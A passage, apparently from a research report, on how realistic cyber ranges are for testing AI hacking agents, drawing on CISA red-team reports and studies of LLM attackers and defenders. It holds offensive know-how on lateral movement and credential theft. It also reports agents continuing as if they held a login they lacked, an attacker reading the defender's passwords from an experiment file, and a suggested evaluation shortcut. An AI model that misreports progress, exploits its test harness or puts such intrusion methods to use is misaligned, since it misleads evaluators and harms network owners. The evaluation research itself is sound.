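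In a 2000 critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh objected that nobody had shown the traffic to be realistic. Lincoln said the traffic resembled that of real bases but published few details of the comparison, apart from word statistics for the mail. Every false alarm had to come from the background traffic, so the false-alarm rates were only as reliable as the simulation. The published descriptions gave no sign of the "crud" common on real networks, such as malformed packets and sudden floods of data from faulty software. The volume also looked low. On the days McHugh examined, a base with "hundreds" of workstations produced about 9 to 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500.

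The base apparently had only four real machines, and one of them generated all the background traffic. Attackers broke into only a few machines, so a contestant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the others. McHugh did not accuse any contestant of doing this. An AI agent could take a similar shortcut in a range where only the machines on the planted path do anything.

McHugh's answer to whether any of this mattered was "Perhaps and perhaps not", and he held that the experimenters had to show that it didn't. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, found that it mattered a great deal for detectors that look for anything unusual. They wrote a detector so crude that it "could not possibly work". It examined one byte of the packet that opens a connection and raised an alarm at any value absent from its training data. The best version,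 which looked at part of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, about as well as the top systems in the original test.

Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, and the same version caught nothing. In the simulation, an unfamiliar address usually belonged to an attacker, whereas a real public web server has new visitors all the time. The detector had relied on a background so clean that anything new was a clue, and an agent attacking a bare range has the same advantage. Mahoney and Chan recommended mixing real traffic into the simulated data. Range builders would find this harder with mail and files, which are full of private information, the reason Lincoln synthesised its traffic.

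## Misconfigurations, privilege escalation and lateral movement

The hurried work that fills a network with clutter also creates the weaknesses an intruder needs. The surveyors lost control of their network through an open folder, a saved login and backups that held everyone's secrets. A range builder could copy all three in an afternoon, but the copy would lack the other mistakes that the same people made for the same reasons, and an experienced operator would notice their absence.

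### How weaknesses accumulate

Suppose that in 2016 the surveyors' new scanner can't save to the file server. The technician, in a hurry, creates an account for it, gives the account administrator rights because nothing less seems to work, and reuses the backup server's password because it is easy to remember. The scanner then works, so nobody checks the account again. When the firm replaces the scanner five years later, the account remains. The firm now has excess permissions, a reused password and a forgotten service account (an account for a program or device instead of a person). The technician probably set up accounts for the plotter and the alarm system the same way, so an operator who finds the scanner's account will look for others like it.

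Other weaknesses build up just as gradually. Employees who change roles often keep access they no longer need, because they seldom report it. Firms keep old software when a program they depend on won't run on anything newer, and other machines then have to accept weaker settings to communicate with it. Larger organisations also have trusts between domains. A domain is a set of accounts and machines under common management, and a trust lets accounts from one domain log in to another. Companies set up trusts when they merge or share a project, and often leave them in place long afterwards.

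### What a government red team found

In 2024, the red team at CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published two unusually detailed accounts of its work. The July report describes a 2023 attack on a large federal agency. The team used an unpatched web server to enter a part of the network that ran Solaris, an older Unix system. Old backup files there, which any user on the machine could read, contained the password hash of a privileged service account. Nobody had used the account for a long time, and its password was weak enough to guess from a common list. The password worked on many servers in that part of the network because most of them had the same local accounts. On the few where someone had changed it, the team got in with a service account that the agency's security scanner used to log in everywhere.

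For months the team controlled the Solaris machines without finding a way into the agency's Windows network, because none of the logins it had stolen worked there. It got in separately, by phishing an employee. It then found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share meant for IT staff. Two of the accounts on the list had wide administrative rights and passwords more than eight years old. The agency had a system that blocked several common ways of reusing stolen logins, but had not enrolled these two accounts in it.

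The agency's domain also had trusts with partner organisations. In one partner's domain, the team cracked a service account's password, but the account had too few rights to reach another machine. That partner's domain had a trust with a second partner's, so the team used the same account to explore the second domain. There it found a more powerful service account, cracked its password and reached a machine. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, partly because the networks have different owners.

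CISA's November report, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, concerns a critical infrastructure organisation. The red team got in through a web shell, a hidden program for controlling a web server remotely, that somebody else had already installed. The organisation's security staff had earlier warned managers about outdated software on the server, and the managers had accepted the risk. The staff then invited outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and one of them broke in through the same software. This changed the managers' minds, and the staff put a firewall in front of the server, but they set it only to monitor traffic. That outsider probably installed the web shell the red team found.

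The team gained access to most of the network because of another old decision. To keep a few legacy systems working, the organisation had switched off a default protection on a file share that held the personal folders of hundreds of Linux users. Once the team had full rights on one machine, it could read all of these folders. It found 61 private keys, which work like passwords, and two of the accounts these keys opened had full rights on hundreds of servers. The team also found 42 servers with a risky setting that stores the login tickets of everyone who connects. It used an unprotected certificate from the file share to take over one of these servers, and through it the domain controller.

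Both organisations were large and American, and CISA presumably publishes the assessments that others can learn the most from. The reports are therefore better evidence of how weaknesses combine than of how common each one is. CISA does mention in them that gaining access to Active Directory is "not unusual" in the team's engagements.

### Signs of a planted path

A range builder usually needs one path that is certain to work. The simplest method is to plant one weakness per step, make sure that each can be exploited, and have each lead to the next. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Active Directory testbed, built for Canada's AI safety institute, with two such chains. In the longer one, the agent begins as an administrator on one server. It has to find an administrator's password-protected archive, guess the password from a list, reuse that password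 on another machine, and then use a folder on the domain controller that too many people can change. Real companies make each of these mistakes, but in this testbed each mistake is useful for only one step of the chain.

An operator would notice if a simulated network contained only the misconfigurations its attack path needed. The critical infrastructure organisation had 42 servers with the same bad setting, whereas a planted path needs only one. In the scanner story, the technician's habits explain the weakness and predict others, but a planted permission often has no such explanation. If a receptionist's account can reset a database administrator's password and nobody else has a similar right, the operator will wonder what job could have required it.

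An attack path that works at every step is also suspicious. The federal agency's forgotten account failed on some servers, and the first partner's cracked account let the team look around but not move to another machine. In a planted chain, each password the agent finds tends to open the next machine. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, add that real exploits sometimes fail or crash the target, which can close off later routes. They warn that turning off account lockouts in a testbed hides the consequences of a wrong guess, since in a real company one extra character in a guessed password may lock the account.

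Planted paths also tend to use a different technique at each step, whereas real attackers have less reason to vary theirs. Once the CISA team controlled the Windows domain at the infrastructure organisation, it entered machine after machine using one method, labelled "Preferred Lateral Movement Technique" in the report. A range that requires ten techniques may therefore be harder in this respect than a network where one works everywhere.

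None of these signs is conclusive alone, because real networks contain some inexplicable permissions. Builders also don't have to rely on a single attack chain. AISI's Zero Energy has no planted path, while A Game of Active Directory (GOAD), the practice network that Happe and Cito used, has many weaknesses. GOAD has three domains and five servers, and its published maps don't show every possible route. Happe and Cito's agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, took over at least one account in each of six two-hour runs and five different accounts overall. It left an average of 6.5 promising leads unexplored per run. It also wasted time in every run on a fruitless task, such as trying to crack a service account's strong password.

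GOAD is also unrealistic because it has far more weaknesses on five servers than an operator would expect, and its users are characters from *Game of Thrones*. The agent noticed the theme and suggested passwords such as "WinterIsComing". Happe and Cito considered this valuable, and penetration testers they spoke to agreed. An attacker in GOAD can draw password guesses for every user from one television series, but real employees choose passwords from their own lives, such as children's names with birth dates or a nearby lake, so an attacker has to learn about each person separately.

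### A collection of greatest hits

Hiring operators to plant the weaknesses solves part of this problem, because an operator who has seen a mistake at a client knows what usually surrounds it and can reproduce those details too. SpecterOps sells its "greatest hits" as ranges and promises that each scenario has "known completion paths".

But a network assembled from the best attacks on several clients may resemble none of them. If five mistakes occur independently, each in 10% of companies, only one company in 100,000 has all five. Mistakes cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but the combination could still be rare. The selection also favours attacks worth retelling. An operator who has exploited a reused password at twenty clients may put something more interesting into the range.

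Ranges can overrepresent a weakness that is common in real networks. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on AI agents that defend networks, uses two ranges built for exercises between attackers and defenders. Both have the same fault in the service that issues digital certificates, which the paper describes as widespread in real companies. An agent that can exploit this fault well can advance in both ranges, but not every company would have the fault.

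A range that packs many well-known attacks into a small network is an efficient way to test whether a model can carry out a particular attack. It provides much weaker evidence of how often an agent would get through a company's network, because the builders have guaranteed that a route exists.

One remedy is to copy a single network with all its mistakes. SpecterOps' *LudusHound* (2025) describes a tool that builds a lab from data about a working company's Active Directory. It says that most labs have only one domain and a couple of workstations, and rarely include the nested groups, logged-in users and excessive permissions of real networks. The copy keeps the clusters of mistakes because it includes ones that no builder would have thought to plant. But a company has to agree to share the data, and the builders still have to supply the documents and everyday activity.

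### The number of routes

A small, clean range may also have fewer routes than a real network. Suppose each account independently has a 0.5% chance of holding a dangerous permission, such as the right to reset an administrator's password. The chance that at least one of *n* accounts holds one is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Accounts | Chance of at least one dangerous permission | Average number |
|---|---|---|
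| 10 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 22 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5 |

The row with 22 accounts matches a commercial range of about 20 machines that *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes. Without planted weaknesses, a range of that size would usually have no dangerous permissions, while a company with 1,000 accounts would almost certainly have several. Builders therefore plant a path, which gives the agent one route where a real intruder might have five.

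The calculation assumes that accounts are independent, but they aren't. Administrators mostly give permissions to groups, so one mistake affects everyone in the group. Suppose the 1,000 accounts form 20 groups of 50, and each group has a 0.5% chance of a dangerous permission. Each account still has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, but the chance that the company has at least one such account falls from 99% to about 10%. If it does have one, it has at least 50. Real companies probably fall in between, since they make mistakes with both groups and single accounts.

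A dangerous permission is useful to an intruder only if they also gain control of an account that holds it. *ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) reports on the directory of a real university with about 30,000 users. Only about 0.02% of ordinary users, perhaps six people, had an attack path to the domain's administrators, so phishing a random user would rarely give an intruder such a path. That figure seems low given how often the government's red team gets in, but it is based on recorded permissions, group memberships and logins. It would miss a route that depends on a former employee's password list. Ranges that plant only faulty permissions leave out the same kind of route.

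Nguyen and colleagues used the university's data to check programs that generate artificial Active Directory networks. Two older generators, DBCreator and ADSimulator, assign permissions at random. Their networks had far more connections than the university's, and the busiest point lay on only 20 to 40% of the shortest routes to the administrators. At the university, most of those routes passed through a few choke points, some of which lay on more than 80% of the routes. The team's own generator, ADSynth, also produced networks with a few choke points on most routes when used on its secure setting. A program for closing attack paths had to remove about 600 connections from a typical ADSimulator network but only 29 from ADSynth's, close to the result for the university.

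If weaknesses have a common history, one would expect choke points. The infrastructure organisation's file share was one, because hundreds of people kept their keys there. Random mistakes spread the routes out, so an agent that misses one route can take another, and a defender who closes one achieves little.

ADSynth's networks also differ from the real one in how many computers people log in to. Most people at the university logged in to one or two computers, and a few staff used as many as 15, but in ADSynth's secure network each of the thirty busiest users was logged in to more than 17. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. Each extra login gives an attacker another place to steal a password, so a range built from these data would make lateral movement too easy. They also had only one real network for comparison, and universities are unusual employers. The older generators are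 still in use. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) tests its methods on them, though it adjusts some networks to imitate a university's and adds real data on who logs in where.

### Firewalls, logins and the cloud

Lateral movement depends on which machines can connect to each other and where people have left their logins. In a flat network, every machine can reach every other. Ghanem criticised CTFs for using flat networks, and one would be a serious fault in a range that represents a bank. But the surveyors' five computers really are on a flat network, so dividing them into four subnets would make the range less realistic.

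Large organisations usually segment their networks with firewalls that allow only certain connections between the parts. This segmentation rarely works equally well everywhere. At the infrastructure organisation, the internet-facing zone gave easy access to the internal network, and Linux machines could contact the Windows domain controller. Yet the CISA team never found a path to the industrial equipment network, even after taking over the domain. An operator would be suspicious of a range where every firewall has exactly one convenient gap.

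The number of machines behind each firewall matters too. The commercial range in *Synthetic APTs* spreads its 20 or so machines over seven segments, so an agent that gets past a firewall has only about three machines to search. A single AI attacker took over the whole range in one session when nobody defended it.

Systems such as backup servers, security scanners and software deployment tools have to cross the firewalls because they need access to almost everything, and an intruder who controls one gains that access. The federal agency's scanner gave the red team access to the remaining Solaris servers, and at the infrastructure organisation, a server for automating administration gave the team access to six sensitive systems. If a range has no such systems, its builders have to invent less likely connections between the segments.

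Attackers find logins in storage, such as old backups, personal folders and the description fields of accounts, and in the memory of a machine while somebody is using it. To get logins from memory, the attacker needs access to the machine at the right time. Administrators at the federal agency worked through intermediary machines called jump servers, and domain administrators, who had the most power, occasionally shared one with lower-ranking colleagues. The CISA team took over one of these servers and waited for a domain administrator to log in. Waiting did not always work. At the infrastructure organisation, the team held several administrators' workstations for weeks, hoping that someone would connect one to a more sensitive network, but as far as it could tell nobody did.

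Ranges shorten the wait for a login to steal. GOAD's simulated users do something at least every five minutes, and in Mamun and colleagues' shorter attack chain, an administrator is already logged in to the machine where the agent starts. These setups test whether an agent can steal a login, but not whether it can judge where to wait and when to give up.

Many companies also link Active Directory to a cloud service such as Microsoft's Entra ID, so that employees can use one password for their PC and their mail. An intruder who controls the machine that synchronises the two may be able to move into the cloud, and a cloud administrator who manages the company's PCs may be able to move from the cloud into the office network. Zero Energy had no such link. The government's 2024 reports are little help to a builder who wants to add one, because the attack paths they describe ran through the organisations'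 own machines. The builder would have to ask operators who have attacked such links more recently.

### Agents in networks with planted weaknesses

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, January 2025) reported the first large test of language models on such networks. The team built MHBench, a set of 40 networks with 22 to 50 machines each. A program generated 30 of the layouts to resemble real networks. The team designed the other ten by hand from earlier research and public reports of attacks, including the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. It planted known weaknesses such as passwords in plain text and outdated web software. The networks had no defenders. The team called the networks' realism a "best effort" because companies keep the details of their networks secret.

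Singer and colleagues also built Incalmo, a system in which a language model chooses broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software carries them out. A later version of the study compared Incalmo with the best of the older systems, in which the model wrote its own commands. Both used Claude Sonnet 4. With five attempts at each network, Incalmo captured at least one important machine or file in 37 of the 40 networks, and the older system did so in 3. When the researchers removed the broad tasks and left the model with small ones, it failed in all ten networks they tried.

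The comparison showed how much the software around a model mattered in 2025. It is weaker evidence about real companies, because the same team built the networks and the tool, and the tool had a library of attacks on known weaknesses. An operator would want to know how many of the planted weaknesses the library had attacks for.

Segmentation explains Incalmo's three failures. In those networks, the agent had to scan once from outside and again from inside, but it didn't seem to account for how results could differ between the two positions. Testing on a flat range would not have revealed this problem.

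The team also studied why the older system failed. In the networks they examined most closely, they judged 47 to 90% of its tasks irrelevant because the planted path didn't need them. These included guessing passwords and looking for misconfigured files. But a misconfigured file share gave the government's team access to most of a real network, so a planted path can make sensible exploration look like a mistake.

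Newer agents do better than earlier ones without Incalmo's help. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran one such agent in eight MHBench networks for an hour each (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026). The agent captured 67 of 164 flags and solved all the small and medium-sized networks. Counting flags this way is a stricter measure than capturing one asset in five attempts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The paper describes an exercise in such a range as "a puzzle with a fixed solution".

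The Canadian testbed shows how much agents gain from knowing the solution. Mamun and colleagues tested five models from late 2025 in three ways. Some agents got an expert's list of steps, some wrote their own list first, and some got only the goal and explored the network themselves. Another copy of the same model judged whether each step succeeded. The table gives the best results.

| Who planned the attack | Shorter chain | Longer chain |
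|---|---|---|
| An expert | 9 of 9 steps (three models) | 6 of 10 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) |
| The agent, from a written plan | 19 of 20 (Opus 4.5) | 8 of 20 (Opus 4.5) |
| The agent, fully on its own | 16 of 20 (Sonnet 4.5) | 10 of 20 (Sonnet 4.5) |

These are the best of several runs, so a typical attempt would do worse. The rows are also hard to compare, because the expert's list had nine or ten steps, while the agents wrote their own lists and could raise their scores by including easy steps. The clearest result is that three models could carry out every step of the shorter chain when an expert told them what to do. Without the expert, agents often got stuck trying to obtain an administrator's login, and some carried on as if they had one.

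The expert's steps include methods as well as results. One step is to download a particular password-stealing program, so an agent that obtained the administrator's login another way could lose a point.

Something similar happened when Opus 4.5 wrote its own plan for the shorter chain. It failed only one of the 20 steps, obtaining the administrator's login, but it found another way to the shared folder and read the protected file, which was the goal of the attack. Even this small testbed had a route that the expert's chain didn't include, and a grader who required every step would have marked the run as a failure.

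## Defenders who watch and respond

The intruder at the surveyors' firm spent an afternoon searching the file server, and nobody noticed. At a bank, someone might have asked why the bookkeeper was suddenly opening thousands of drawings. Operators plan around the risk of being noticed from the first hour, because one careless action can undo all their progress. Most ranges for testing AI agents leave out this risk. There are several kinds of defence, and each affects an attacker differently, but critics often say only that such a range has "no defences".

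### Four kinds of defence

Preventive controls make an intruder's next step impossible or harder. If the surveyors' backup server had accepted logins only from the technician's PC, the login saved on the bookkeeper's PC would have been useless. Firewalls, software updates and narrow permissions are also preventive. These controls work even if nobody notices the intruder, but an intruder loses only time when an attempt fails, so an agent can keep trying until it runs out of tokens.

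Endpoint protection is software on each machine that blocks or reports suspicious behaviour. It might stop a known password-stealing program as soon as the program starts. The attacker then needs another method or another machine, but keeps everything gained so far unless somebody follows up on the report.

Logs that nobody reads don't hinder an attack, though they help investigators afterwards. CISA found that the federal agency it attacked in 2023 didn't collect, keep or analyse its logs effectively, which helps explain how the red team could stay on the Solaris servers for months.

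Responders, whether people in a security operations center or AI agents, change the network during the attack. They can disconnect a machine, reset passwords, or call a bookkeeper to ask whether she logged in at midnight. An intruder can lose a week's work in a minute, and anything learned during reconnaissance may no longer be true.

Attacking a network without responders is a different task for an operator, because when somebody may respond, every action carries a risk, and much of the skill lies in deciding which actions are worth it. Scanning every machine at once, for example, saves time but is easy to notice. With nobody watching, the best plan is to try everything as fast as possible, so an agent that does this isn't being careless, but its run doesn't show whether it could work more carefully if it had to. Strong preventive controls like those on Zero Energy, which had no SOC, don't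 make up for the lack of responders.

### Alerts without a penalty

AISI acknowledged the problem in April 2026, when it reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones. It wrote that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. It therefore could not say "for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

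Penalizing alerts is the simplest substitute for responders. An evaluator could deduct points for each alert or end the run after a certain number. Both rules are easy to repeat, but they assume how a SOC would respond instead of testing it. Ending the run at the first alert assumes that the SOC acts on every alert. Deducting points requires weighing alerts against progress, and it is hard to say how many alerts should cancel out the takeover of a domain.

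The evaluator could instead report the number of alerts alongside the number of steps and let readers assume their own response rate. Suppose a run set off six alerts. If a SOC acts on one alert in ten, the chance that it acted on none of the six is 53%. If it acts on half of them, the chance is under 2%. The count still depends on how the builders tuned the alerts and on what the agent was told, since an agent that wasn't asked to be discreet may set off many alerts it could have avoided.

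### The odds of finishing 32 steps

A long attack gives defenders many chances to catch the attacker. Suppose an agent has to complete 32 steps, as on The Last Ones, and can fail only by being caught. If defenders have probability *p* of catching and removing it at each step, the agent finishes with probability (1 − *p*)³². That is 52% when *p* is 2%, and 19% when *p* is 5%.

| Assumption | Chance of finishing |
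|---|---|
| 2% chance of removal at every step | 52% |
| 5% at every step | 19% |
| Half of companies ignore all alerts; the rest remove the agent with 4% chance per step | 64% |
| 5% at every step, but the attacker can start again twice | 48% |
| 15% at each of four steps, none at the others | 52% |

The 2% chance of removing the agent at each step might come from a SOC that ignores most of its alerts. Suppose one step in five sets off an alert, and the SOC acts on one alert in ten. An average complete attack then sets off about six alerts, yet more than half of attempts succeed. If the SOC acted on half its alerts, only 3% would succeed, with the same software. Ignored alerts also tend to cluster, because a SOC too busy for one alert will probably be too busy for the next. If half of companies ignore every alert and the others have a 4% chance of removing the agent at each step, the average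 is still 2%, but the attacker's chance of success rises to 64%.

Attackers who are removed can also try again. If the chance of being caught is 5% per step, three attempts from the start give a 48% chance that at least one succeeds, provided the defenders learn nothing from the first two. Defenders may also fail to remove the attacker completely. If being caught only forces the attacker to repeat the current step from another machine, the same 5% chance adds fewer than two steps on average to the whole attack.

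Finally, the risk of detection is unlikely to be spread evenly across steps. A 15% chance of detection at each of four steps gives the agent the same 52% chance of finishing as a 2% chance at every step. But the agent completes an average of 17 steps if those four come first and almost 31 if they come last. An evaluator who reports average steps would therefore give the same agent very different scores on two ranges that it finishes equally often.

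### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put a defender into the range instead of assuming a detection rate. They ran an AI attacker on a network first without a defender, then with an AI defender that watched the logs and traffic and could change passwords, add firewall rules, stop programs and cut off machines. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where most of the team works.

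The team tested three ways of placing defenders on two of the MHBench networks, with an hour for each run: one defender on a single machine that looked important to the attack, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender controlling all the machines from a central point. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Placement of defenders | Small network (6 flags) | Large network (30 flags) |
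|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| On a single machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| On every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One in control of all machines | 0 | 0 |

A defender on a single machine achieved little because the networks contained duplicate servers. In the small network, the defender secured one web server, and the attacker got in through another with the same fault. The large network had ten such servers. A company with ten equally vulnerable entry points would be unusual, but the result fits the earlier point that mistakes come in clusters.

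An operator would question the zeros on the large network because the defenders there blocked so many connections that every server became unreachable. In a real company, customers and employees would have called to complain within minutes, and a manager would have ordered the SOC to remove the blocks. Nobody used these servers, so the defenders faced no penalty for cutting them off, just as attackers on The Last Ones faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

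According to the paper's summary, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. That range leaves out the weaker defender placements, with which the attacker still captured four of six flags (67%) and, on the large network, captured about as many flags against a single defender as against none. The 55% appears to come from a different experiment, in which the attacker took six machines instead of eleven.

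That experiment used an enterprise range, the seven-segment commercial network mentioned earlier. Its builder, which supplies cyber exercises to governments and armed forces, also provided a military range of about 15 machines representing a healthcare provider and a government agency. On both ranges, the defender started half an hour before the attacker and had a plan of the network and the administrator passwords for every machine.

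With no defender on the enterprise range, the attacker took 11 machines in a little over four hours, using only default and reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools. With Opus 4.6 defending, it needed 12 hours and took only six machines, but these still gave it control of the domain. Opus 4.6 had changed every password in the domain but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found a new administrator password in the record of the defender's commands. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. But it changed no domain passwords and later locked itself out, and the attacker again took 11 machines.

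On the military range, the attacker compromised no machines against either defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini never detected it and put its firewall rules on its own machine, where they protected nothing. In that case, strong passwords and automatic limits on login attempts, already part of the range, kept the attacker out. A table of results would still show both defenders as equally successful.

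The comparison with the undefended military range is also less dramatic than it looks. The attacker took 16 machines there over about 48 hours in several sessions, while the defended runs lasted only about five and seven hours. It took three machines in one undefended session of just over four hours, which is a fairer comparison with the zero it took in the defended runs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add that the attacker was noisy even though they had told it to be stealthy, so their results probably make detection look easier than it would be against a more careful attacker.

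Adding a defender also gave the attacker a new target. In one run, the two agents shared a management computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which included the administrator passwords. The team then moved the agents to separate machines. An operator would accept an attack on a company's monitoring system as realistic, since real intruders attack those systems too, but would throw out a run that succeeded because of a file that was part of the experiment.

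### Twenty runs on the same two ranges

*Synthetic APTs*, published in June 2026 by mostly the same team, used these ranges again. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker, this time instructed to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. It attacked each range twice as each group, once against each defender. A run lasted about six hours, including the defender's half-hour head start.

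| Defender | Machines taken, enterprise range | Machines taken, military range |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| alias2-mini | 6, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 |

The paper counts all ten enterprise runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or stalemates. It concludes that network layout alone decided the outcome. The military range had well-separated segments, while the enterprise range let an attacker move freely after getting in.

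The ranges clearly mattered more than the defenders, but "alone" goes too far. In the enterprise range, the attacker took an average of 9.8 machines against alias2-mini and 4.6 against Opus 4.6, which is a large difference in cleanup work. The sharp division between the ranges also depends on how runs were labelled. One enterprise run in which the attacker took two machines counts as a win for the attacker, while a military run with the same total counts as a defence. In the military run, the attacker reached two only after the defender had finished. With only two ranges, nobody can separate the effect of layout from that of passwords, since the enterprise range had factory passwords on its security tools.

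Defenders took between eight minutes and more than two hours to notice the attacker, and in three runs they never did. In one of those three, the attacker took control of the entire enterprise domain within 84 minutes. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defender's management software and used it to control the machines. One defender caused five incidents itself by tightening settings too aggressively, and another ran a script that left a readable password on a workstation, where the attacker found it.

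### Two organisations and one red team

The best recent evidence about human SOCs comes from *A Tale of Two SOCs*, which CISA published in August 2026. CISA's red team used similar methods to attack two unnamed American organisations at the same time, a provider of government services and a water utility.

At the government organisation, the red team found a web application with a default password, used it to send phishing emails from an internal address, and took over four PCs. Endpoint protection raised alerts, but *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the SOC was receiving thousands of false alarms, many ranked as more serious than the real alerts. Staff examined some of the alerts the red team had caused, but marked the activity as a false alarm because they couldn't work out who owned the system or what it was for. The organisation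 had several SOCs with different security products, and none could see what the others saw. The red team read the SOC's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion. Nobody had, and the organisation learned of it from CISA.

At the utility, three employees clicked on malicious links. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), each click triggered only a medium-severity alert, and the SOC isolated the three PCs after about 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which cut off the red team completely. To continue the test, CISA switched to assumed compromise, and the utility's IT staff ran the team's program on a designated machine.

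From that machine, the team found a readable password for a service account with excessive rights, which led to control of the domain. The team then reached the cloud, where a disabled account owned an application with permission to read and send every employee's email. The team reactivated the account and gained access to all the mailboxes. Neither organisation had extended its cloud access rules from people to applications. The utility's SOC noticed unusual requests to the cloud service, but only after the team had gained access. It also quarantined a machine the team was using to try to reach the industrial equipment.

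*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports the outcome as a pass for the utility. That is fair for the phishing attack but generous for the rest of the exercise, because the red team ended with full control of both networks. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's speed to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting staff act quickly, not to a bigger budget. WaterISAC serves the water industry and has reason to favour that explanation, but CISA also stressed that SOC staff need clear authority to act. The government organisation's failure was not unusual. The critical infrastructure organisation in CISA's November 2024 report found signs of the red team but failed to act on them promptly.

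The same endpoint protection raised alerts in both organisations, so installing it in a range would not determine which of the two the range represents. The organisations differed in what people did in the 20 minutes after the alerts. To represent the government organisation, a range builder might need only many false alarms and some SOC mailboxes for the attacker to read, with no responders.

Agents on The Last Ones begin with access to the network, so they skip the stage at which the utility's SOC did best. The second half of CISA's test skipped it too, because the utility's own staff had put the red team's program on a machine. The SOC presumably left it running for that reason. The test showed how much an intruder with a secure foothold could do, but not how likely an intruder was to get one. The SOC's three quick responses don't show that either, because an attacker can send more emails.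 Even if a SOC isolates 95% of phished PCs in time, an attacker who gets 14 employees to click has about an even chance of keeping access to at least one PC.

### AI agents in place of a SOC

The AI defenders made some believable mistakes. Changing every domain password but forgetting the monitoring system is what a tired administrator might do, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare it to human defenders' oversights. The AI defenders' working conditions are much less believable. They start half an hour before an attack that is certain to come, and can change any password or firewall without asking the system's owner. A real SOC may wait months for a serious intrusion, and most of its alerts in the meantime will be false.

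The lack of users to trick also makes the defender's job easier, because the defender gets credit for stopping phishing attacks that could not have succeeded. CISA's red team got into both organisations because somebody clicked, but in one April run on the military range, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails and no user reacted to any of them.

Speed is harder to compare. The utility's staff isolated each PC within 20 minutes, while the AI defenders in June often took longer than that just to notice the attacker. But the staff had a specific alert from a specific PC, and the AI defenders often had to recognise an attack from scans and failed logins. Models stronger than Opus 4.6 have also appeared since. Using a model doesn't in itself make a defender unrealistically fast or slow, so evaluators should publish the defender's response times and let operators compare them with those of SOCs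 they have faced.

One clear advantage of AI defenders over people is that evaluators can afford to use them repeatedly. On the large MHBench network, a single Opus 4.6 defender controlling every machine cost $1.31 for the hour, and thirty separate ones cost $63. Repetition is necessary because results vary between runs. In June, five attackers each took between two and eight machines against the same defending model on the same range. The attackers had different instructions, which explains some of that spread, but a single run would still have been a poor guide to the others.

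Builders could make the AI defender's job more like a SOC's at little expense by adding false alarms from simulated users, making it wait for permission before disconnecting a server, and penalizing it for each hour of lost service. An operator could then review the defender's log as well as the attacker's, looking for responses no company would tolerate. The most direct check would be to have a human SOC defend the same range several times and compare the two defenders on what they notice, how long they take, and what they shut down.

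## How operators' judgments are gathered and how far to trust them

No published study has asked red-team operators to judge a range built for testing AI agents and then checked their judgments against real networks. The nearest evidence comes from a workshop on defensive AI, a questionnaire given to defenders after an exercise, and experiments in which professional attackers worked in simulated networks. These sources provide a fair amount of guidance on how to ask experts for judgments, but less evidence on whether those judgments are right.

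### Ways of asking

Suppose an evaluator has built the surveyors' network as a range and wants an operator's opinion of it. The simplest method is to let the operator look around and write down whatever seems wrong. This can turn up faults that nobody thought to ask about, such as nineteen accounts created on the same afternoon. But if the operator doesn't mention the backup server, the evaluator can't tell whether it looked right or the operator never opened it.

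With a checklist, reviewers judge every listed feature, so their answers can be compared. The list covers only what its author thought of, and some reviewers will tick a box for a feature they have barely looked at. It also draws their attention to the listed features, so it is better to collect free comments first.

Researchers can use a questionnaire after an exercise to gather the impressions of dozens of people with little effort. Those people answer from memory, though, and a builder can't tell from a realism score of 5 out of 7 what to fix. In a workshop, experts can question each other's claims and decide which faults matter most, but one confident speaker may sway the rest.

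Attempting the range takes the most time, but it exposes faults that inspection misses, such as a saved login that looks right but doesn't work. The operator learns little about machines off the chosen route, and a failed attempt is ambiguous. Experts who searched Zero Energy found no route through it, either because none existed or because they missed it. It helps to hear what the attacker is thinking. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes pilots for a large experiment on deception in which trained observers encouraged attackers to think aloud, so the team could connect a remark about confusion with the machine that caused it. The team dropped this practice in the main experiment because there were too many participants to observe.

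Reviewers can see from an agent's logs which features of the range affected the result. If the agent never opened the survey drawings, their quality made no difference to its score. But reviewers can't learn anything from the logs about the machines the agent ignored, and if they already know the agent succeeded, they may find its route more obvious than it was.

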